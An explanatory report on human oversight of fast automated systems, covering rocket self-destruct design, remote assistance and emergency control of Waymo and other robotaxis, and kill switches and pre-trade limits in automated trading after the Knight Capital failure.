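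The opposite mistake is to destroy a working rocket just because it is off course. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 left French Guiana on the wrong heading and passed over the town of Kourou, but still put its satellites into orbit. The FAA's guidance uses this flight as an example of a healthy rocket that should be allowed to continue if the risk along its new path is acceptable. Engineers can examine such paths before launch, but an officer could hardly calculate the risk during flight. In the earlier example, a four-second pause for a veto would let the impact point move another 19 kilometres.

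Designers have also put more effort into making these systems fire than into preventing them from firing wrongly. Suppose a rocket carries two independent units, either of which can destroy it. If each unit fails to fire when needed once in 100 times, both will fail only once in 10,000. But if each fires wrongly on one flight in 10,000, the rocket will be wrongly destroyed on about two flights in 10,000. The second unit therefore makes the public safer but puts the rocket at slightly more risk. RCC 319 allows the launch operator to formally accept this kind of risk if it does not endanger people, which seems reasonable for a satellite launch.

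A destruct system that fires by accident could kill astronauts before their escape system worked. In March 2023, NASA warned that commercial systems for uncrewed rockets lacked its standard protections against this. NASA requires the destruct system on a crewed rocket to stay safe after any two faults. Adding another unit cannot achieve this, so each unit needs its own safeguards. Designers can also shut down the engines first and delay the explosion while the crew escapes. The impact point hardly moves once the engines have stopped, so the delay adds little danger for people on the ground.

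## Robotaxis that ask distant people for advice

A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver on board, has to brake for a pedestrian without consulting anyone. Many of its other decisions are less urgent. For example, if the car cannot tell whether a lane is closed, it can slow down or stop and send a question to a person in a distant office.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how they use these people. His office reported on the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven would disclose how often its staff help the vehicles.

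### Advice and control

California's 2026 regulations, set out in the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving, including steering, braking and accelerating, in real time from outside the driver's seat. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may also give it a new goal or alert it that it needs to stop, but does not drive.

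The state expects more of remote drivers, who need a permit, a licence held for at least three years and a nearly clean driving record. Remote assistants need a valid licence and training for each type of request. The state's testing rules require both to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. Remote assistants can therefore override the car, but this is of little use against a sudden hazard, especially if they look at a car only when it sends a question.

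Most of the companies told Markey that they offer only assistance. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that nobody can remotely steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks, which act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

Tesla is the exception. According to its letter to Markey, staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. The 10 mph cap offsets much of the delay, because the car in the first section's example would travel about 9 metres at that speed in the two seconds before it responded to a remote driver, compared with 27 metres at 30 mph.

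Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter describes a typical request. A car finds unusual traffic controls at a pickup and drop-off point. It stops and sends an agent in Las Vegas a view of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays stopped if something is in the way. If the agent cannot solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

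Waymo's cars ask a remote human agent for input whenever more context might help, even if they could confidently continue, and they do not always stop first. Waymo's software passes each request to an available agent with the right training. Questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. On average, an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. The agent then returns to a pool that serves the whole fleet.

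The car can also decline the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's published examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

The remote human's role depends on the decision. May Mobility's agents approve moves that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, so a human is in the loop for those moves. If a child runs into the road, the human is out of the loop because the car has to brake before anyone could answer.

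Remote assistance tolerates delay better than remote driving does, because the assistant usually answers one question instead of making constant corrections, and the answer often stays true for a while. A lorry blocking a lane, for example, will probably still be there in five seconds. The assistant chooses a way forward and leaves the driving to the vehicle, as planners do when they set waypoints for a Mars rover.

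Suppose the signals take 0.3 seconds in total and the agent takes 6 seconds to answer. If the signal time doubles, the wait grows by about 5%, which hardly matters when the car is parked. If someone is driving the car remotely at 30 mph, the same extra 0.3 seconds means the car travels another 4 metres before it responds.

However, some answers go out of date quickly. A police officer may wave the car forward and then change the signal while the agent is typing, so the car has to notice the change itself. Waiting can also do harm because a robotaxi that stops in a busy street, unlike a rover on Mars, may block a bus or an ambulance.

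### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff handle collisions, conversations with the police and other complicated events.

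The ratio is weak evidence that the cars need little help. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour across the fleet, so the agents could have answered one request for about every three miles driven. The true rate is probably far lower, because agents need some idle time to be able to answer within seconds. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but it treats the numbers as a trade secret.

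Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The company attributes the drop to cars that are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The percentages show that the kinds of requests have changed, but not how many there are.

An average also doesn't show how long cars wait when many request help at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The wait then depends much more on the number of available agents than on network speed.

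### How long the signals take

Markey also asked about latency. The companies' letters and their later correspondence with his office give these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 (median) | none reported |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 (median) | none reported |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Zoox | none reported | 333 |
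| Nuro | 200 | none reported |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | none reported |
| Tesla | none reported | none reported |
| Aurora | none reported | none reported |

Waymo compares its median signal delays to the blink of an eye. But half of its signals take longer than the median, which does not show how much longer. May Mobility's worst-case delay is more than three times its usual delay.

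Waymo says that latency depends more on the route through the network than on distance, and points out that its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the overseas centres are 100 milliseconds slower. Both have a point, since light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 12,000-kilometre cable to the Philippines would add at least 60 milliseconds, while 1,000 miles adds only about 8.

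Delays like these would probably make remote driving dangerous. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can be enough. In the newer experiments described in the first section, steering deteriorated or failed at delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds. A remote driver in the Philippines, with pictures arriving 250 milliseconds late, would be in that range before sending any command. Waymo gives sensitivity to latency as its reason for never having used remote driving.

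These experiments reveal little about remote assistance, because the subjects were steering rather than answering questions for a car that could drive itself. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a latency at which assistance becomes dangerous, but argues that an agent looking at an outdated picture could give bad advice in an emergency. The companies reply that the car never depends on advice to avoid a collision and would reject advice that had become unsafe. An incident involving a school bus in Texas tested the second claim.

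### Austin, 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that fold out from its side. The road has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. It was a clear morning, in daylight.

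In Texas, drivers going either way on such a road must stop for the bus and stay stopped. A Waymo car with nobody inside, heading east in the left lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car moved off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without a crash.

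The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and its preliminary report does not give the agent's response time or the reason for the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent worked in Michigan rather than overseas. An outdated picture also seems unlikely because the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it drove past, so a picture that was a second or two old should have shown them out.

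### Do the cars reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox was especially firm, promising that its robotaxi would not act on guidance "that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In Austin, however, Waymo's car acted on incorrect guidance.

One incident does not show how often this happens. Waymo says it checks before every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. In the cyclist example, the agent suggested a path, but the car waited because its own sensors detected someone about to enter it.

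A car that can refuse to drive into a cyclist may still accept a wrong answer about the law. In Austin, the agent's answer about the bus determined whether the car was allowed to move. If the car requested help because its software could not read the signals, it had little evidence with which to reject that answer. If the software had read them correctly, the agent's mistake outweighed the correct reading.

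The car could presumably still have braked for a child. In an earlier filing about school buses, Waymo said the sensors its cars use to avoid people kept working fully as the cars passed the buses. That is a safeguard, but the law makes drivers stop because a child may step out when it is too late to brake.

Human advice made the car less safe here, because the car had already stopped and only had to stay there. Waymo could let one agent's "yes" keep the car where it was, but require a second agent to agree with a "no" near a school bus. Perseverance's software similarly accepts a new position only after two calculations match. Asking a second agent would take a few seconds, and a stationary car can usually wait that long.

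Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the companies overstate the importance of the distinction between advice and driving. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. The Austin case supports that view, because the agent's answer set the car moving even though the agent never operated the brakes.

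Markey had asked the companies to describe any crash, near-miss or similar event involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had no such crash or near-miss. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and declined to answer the question, calling the details confidential. When the NTSB published its preliminary findings in March, a Waymo spokesperson said the company would remain "a committed and collaborative party to the investigation", according to School Bus Fleet.

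### A problem older than the wrong answer

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, at first because of a software fault. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to a software release from August 2025. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

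The January incident therefore happened after the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it is reviewing came after Waymo said the update was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school bus citation since March.

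In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, expressed confidence that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and said that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of illegal passes in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but there are also far more human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. A fair comparison would have to count how many stopped buses each group encountered, as well as how many it illegally passed.

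### Limits set before the trip

Remote staff cannot prevent a sudden collision, so much of the human control over a robotaxi comes from decisions people make before it sets off. Engineers define the conditions in which the self-driving system can work, which may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. The industry calls this operating envelope an operational design domain.

California requires companies to test their vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble each domain before taking them onto public roads. Before applying for a permit to test without a driver, a company must drive 50,000 miles in the domain with a person in the driver's seat, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The state sets some limits itself. For example, driverless heavy trucks may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots.

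A narrower operating domain might have prevented the Austin incident. Before the recall, the school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when students are usually getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had complied. Koopman reports that Waymo refused. If it had agreed, an empty Waymo car would probably not have been facing a school bus at 7:55 a.m. The restriction would have cost Waymo fares in the morning and afternoon, but it would not have required a faster network or a better-trained agent.

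People also decide in advance how a trip should end if it cannot continue. California calls this fallback state a minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. If an Aurora truck gets no response, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Waymo say their cars can pull over without a connection, and Motional's come to a controlled stop.

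Markey's office argues that having to pull over when the link fails shows that the cars depend on timely human advice. They do depend on it to finish some trips, but the companies claim only that a car can stop safely without advice, and both can be true. The office has a stronger case when it questions whether a car can always get off the road by itself. California's definition does not require the stopping place to be out of traffic, and the state has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a human driver. Such a car may have reduced its own risk of a crash while blocking the traffic behind it.

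### Rules about delay

Companies that apply to California to test vehicles without a driver, or to put them into service, must now disclose the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the remote assistant. They must also describe the tests that showed their operations could cope with those delays. The provision sets no upper limit on latency, but it does require the maximum, which most companies left out of their answers to Markey. Companies must also summarise response times and what prompts a request, which is useful because the assistant can take many times longer to think than the signal takes to travel.

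Markey's office found no federal standard for the latency of remote assistance, so each company decides how much delay is acceptable, except in states with their own rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate in March 2026. His office also announced plans for a bill that would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and require companies to report on their operations. A latency limit would probably not have changed the answer in Austin. A reporting requirement could help more if it made companies count how often their agents answer wrongly and how often the cars act on those answers.

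## The San Francisco blackout and emergency control of driverless fleets

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals there went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns to go. Waymo designs its cars to do the same, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote agents before going, and by early evening the agents could not keep up with the requests.

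### What happened that evening

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote agents rose well above their usual level, and the agents took longer to answer. A car that has asked for confirmation at a dark signal waits for a reply, so some cars stood at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its rides and hurried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

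The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for every car. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Some of the stopped cars were stuck in traffic rather than waiting at a dark signal.

The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The filing lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. Stopped cars also held up the city's public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is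 too low because its staff had to put more urgent work ahead of filing reports.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor texted Waymo about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the company suspended its service.

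### Did the mobile network fail?

Several experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo partly confirmed the theory when a spokesperson said that the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*).

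Waymo's public account a day later and its filing in January both mentioned only the backlog of requests. Dnistran (2025) asked the company whether slow mobile data had played a part, but *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* includes no answer.

Network trouble probably lengthened some of the waits, but it was unlikely to be the main cause. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, which would be surprising if most had needed an answer and had no connection. The dispatchers' hotline calls also suggest a shortage of people, because they got through but nobody was free to help. Only Waymo's own records could show how much the network added to the delays.

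### More questions than people could answer

Such a backlog can build quickly. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, the number Waymo gave for February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes for an agent.

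A faster network would hardly help. Suppose signals take 0.3 seconds of the 30, during which the agent can do nothing else. Even if signals took no time, the agents could answer only about 141 requests a minute, and the backlog would still grow by 59 a minute. To stop it growing, Waymo would need 30 more agents, or cars that made 30% fewer requests.

In practice the backlog would level off, because a car waiting for one answer does not ask for another. Suppose the 200 requests a minute come from 829 moving cars, each asking about once every four minutes. As cars stop, requests fall, and the queue stops growing when about 580 cars are still moving. Those cars send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 250 cars, about 30% of the fleet, would be stationary at any moment even with every connection working, each for a little under two minutes.

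A real queue could be worse than this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of people alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent tells the second car in a line to go while the first is still waiting for an answer, the agent has wasted 30 seconds.

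Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith also raised the possibility that the agents sent advice but the cars rejected it. Waymo did not mention this possibility in its later account.

### Where a stopped car does harm

Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, because crossing at the wrong moment could cause a crash and an answer usually takes only a few seconds. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager whom Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell interviewed, thought stopping was safer than driving on aimlessly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told them that other drivers will go around one stalled Waymo, but that several together look dangerous.

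Penn is right about the people in and near the car, but the patient waiting for the ambulance was also at risk, and no sensor on the car could detect that. A stop that is safe for one car in light traffic may be dangerous when dozens of cars stop at once on roads that emergency crews need.

Smith wants engineers to set a minimum standard for the fallback state. Under SAE J3016, the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A stricter definition would give Waymo a reason to make its cars pull over before waiting for advice, although relabelling them would not by itself have cleared the streets.

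### Whether Waymo should have seen it coming

Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had more cars needing help than it could handle, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, that they had worked well in smaller outages, and that this outage was unusually large.

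These accounts agree on how the failure happened but differ over whether Waymo should have foreseen it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal car safety regulator, told Axios that a blackout is "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Waymo had programmed its cars to handle dark signals, but it seems not to have done the simple calculation of how many cars might request help with them at once. There had also been a warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response.

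Suspending service at 5 p.m. instead of 5:55 might not have helped much. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. An empty car still has to return to its depot or find somewhere to park, and may pass through more junctions where the traffic lights are out. To avoid the jam, Waymo would probably have had to act by mid-afternoon. It did begin recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. By then firefighters had already had to move a Waymo car that was in their way at the burning substation. That supports Koopman's criticism, although warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards.

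Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make companies keep backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports this proposal, because ten cars could not overwhelm 70 agents however bad the blackout. Koopman worries more about an earthquake, which could block roads, cut the network and fill the emergency lines at the same time.

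### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars send requests for confirmation. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars with this information cross dark junctions "more decisively". An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not say how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have the capacity to respond faster.

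This remedy suits a growing fleet best, since Waymo does not have to hire more agents for every new car. It also helps when the network is down. But it removes a human check at junctions that are more confusing than usual. How much that matters depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait when its software would have gone, and Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not include that figure. If the agents nearly always said yes, the check mostly added delay. Agents could also be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin three weeks later.

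Waymo could have hired more agents or run fewer cars instead of delegating these decisions, since neither distance nor signal speed forced it to delegate. It chose the cheaper course, which may also be the better one.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

San Francisco asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test those plans in exercises with the city, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. California had already passed a law in 2024 on how driverless fleets should respond in emergencies, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that implement the law.

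Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. A May 2024 version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) also required that the person who answers be able to disable the car, let an official at the scene move it, or move it as the official directs. Someone who could only take a message could not clear the way for a blocked ambulance, however quickly they answered.

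Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an electronic message called a geofencing directive. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area, and no more of its cars may enter. If any do enter, the state can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

A geofencing directive avoids the queue because one decision covers every car, so agents don't have to look at each one. It lets officials reduce the area where the cars can operate while they are already on the road. But the message may not reach the cars if the mobile network is down.

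The two-minute limit also applies to sending the direction, so a company can meet it while its cars are still in the area. A car boxed in at a junction cannot leave, whatever its instructions. American rocket safety rules count the time until an abort has taken effect, and a similar measure would be more useful here. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on the day of the blackout, the city sent companies messages to avoid the Chinatown fire. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car out of the way.

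The new rules did not end the disruption. KQED reports that a city supervisor sent a letter of inquiry about a further traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, three days after the deadline.

### Barred from the freeway

The state's new regulations also let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates, without suspending the whole service. In November 2026 the department took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways.

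On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that the company filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that the recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles and that a software update improved how the cars recognise scenes and choose routes. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

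On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV's restriction, imposed on 11 November, bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California, but not on other streets. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective action that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

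More remote agents might not have prevented these incidents. During the blackout the cars sent too many requests for help, but nothing prompts a car to send one if it fails to recognise that a road is closed. Even if it did, at 65 mph it would travel nearly 900 metres in the 30 seconds that an answer takes in the queue example. Stopping in a fast lane to wait would itself be dangerous.

Withdrawing permission is a very slow override. The withdrawal came six days after the incident on Route 101, too late to protect anyone working there at the time. However, it applies to every car at once, needs no radio link or agent, and prevents the next incident even if nobody has found the fault. This is useful for a fleet whose cars run similar software, because they may all make the same mistake. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with three cars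 driving into the same closure.

Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If the figure holds on freeways, riders who switch to human drivers may be less safe while the restriction lasts. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of the risk to a road crew working behind cones.

To get its permission back, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). As of 18 November, the restriction was still in force and the DMV had given no date for a decision. Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

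## Automated trading: order limits, kill switches and market pauses

Stock traders do not approve automated orders one by one, even when they work a few miles from the exchange, because faster competitors would trade first. When the price of a share-index futures contract jumps in Chicago, a fund in New York that holds the same shares is briefly underpriced, and only the first firm to send a buy order gets the bargain.

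Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured arbitrage opportunities in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each hardly changed, so firms kept paying to be faster. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

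Many races between trading firms now happen inside a single data centre. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) timed them using the London Stock Exchange's message records. Each large British share had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to approve an order takes at least 150,000 times as long as that.

In a market that fills orders first come, first served, a firm that waits for human approval will lose to faster rivals, so each firm has little choice about delegating to machines. Physics limits how fast a signal can travel, but exchanges and regulators decide whether the earliest order gets priority. Until March 2020, for example, Taiwan's stock exchange collected orders during the trading day and matched them every few seconds.

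Some trading is also automated simply because there is too much of it for people to handle. A broker usually splits a large order into many small ones, to avoid moving the price, and sends them to several exchanges. The software that ruined Knight Capital did this job.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated its failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that Knight's order router received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount.

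In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was no longer safe to run, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg should stop, and nobody had tested the function since.

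Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost over $460 million.

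That is nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person approving one trade every second, day and night, would have needed 46 days.

Knight could have prevented the loss without having a person approve each trade. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

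After the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate an automatic stop at the limit would have acted in the first second.

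The staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing a recent change is a normal response to a fault, but here it left the old Power Peg code on those servers, and new orders carrying the flag activated it there too.

Knight's technology staff had time to disconnect the router during the 45 minutes, but the firm had given them no guidance about when to do so, and disconnecting it would have left customers' orders unfilled. They had to decide while the firm was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, whereas launch ranges settle such questions before liftoff.

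In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Pre-trade limits and kill functions

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Most of its requirements took effect in July 2011. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that appear to duplicate earlier ones.

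These checks must happen before the order reaches the market. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5* guide explains that the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send orders to an exchange unfiltered. Fast traders had liked naked access partly because every check takes time.

Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and the penalty was $12 million (SEC, 2013). When Knight first assessed its controls against the rule, in 2011, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

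The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm. Before using it, the firm must limit how many securities it trades, how many exchanges it uses, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. These limits form an operating envelope, and the authorisation approves in advance every order within it.

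The regulation also requires a throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has run. When the count reaches a preset number, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle suits a fault like Knight's because excessive repetition triggers it, whatever the cause.

Firms must also have a kill function, an override that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not traded. It cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of shares. Cancelling existing orders also does little good if the software keeps sending new ones, so the regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting the algorithm down. The shutdown must not itself disrupt the market, which could happen if a firm with many open orders suddenly stopped trading at a bad moment.

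Someone also has to know when to use the kill function. The firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made another 7,400 trades and built up about $12 million more in positions in five seconds. The automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage until a person can read the alert and act.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

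On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system let traders enter either a value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order was worth about $444 billion.

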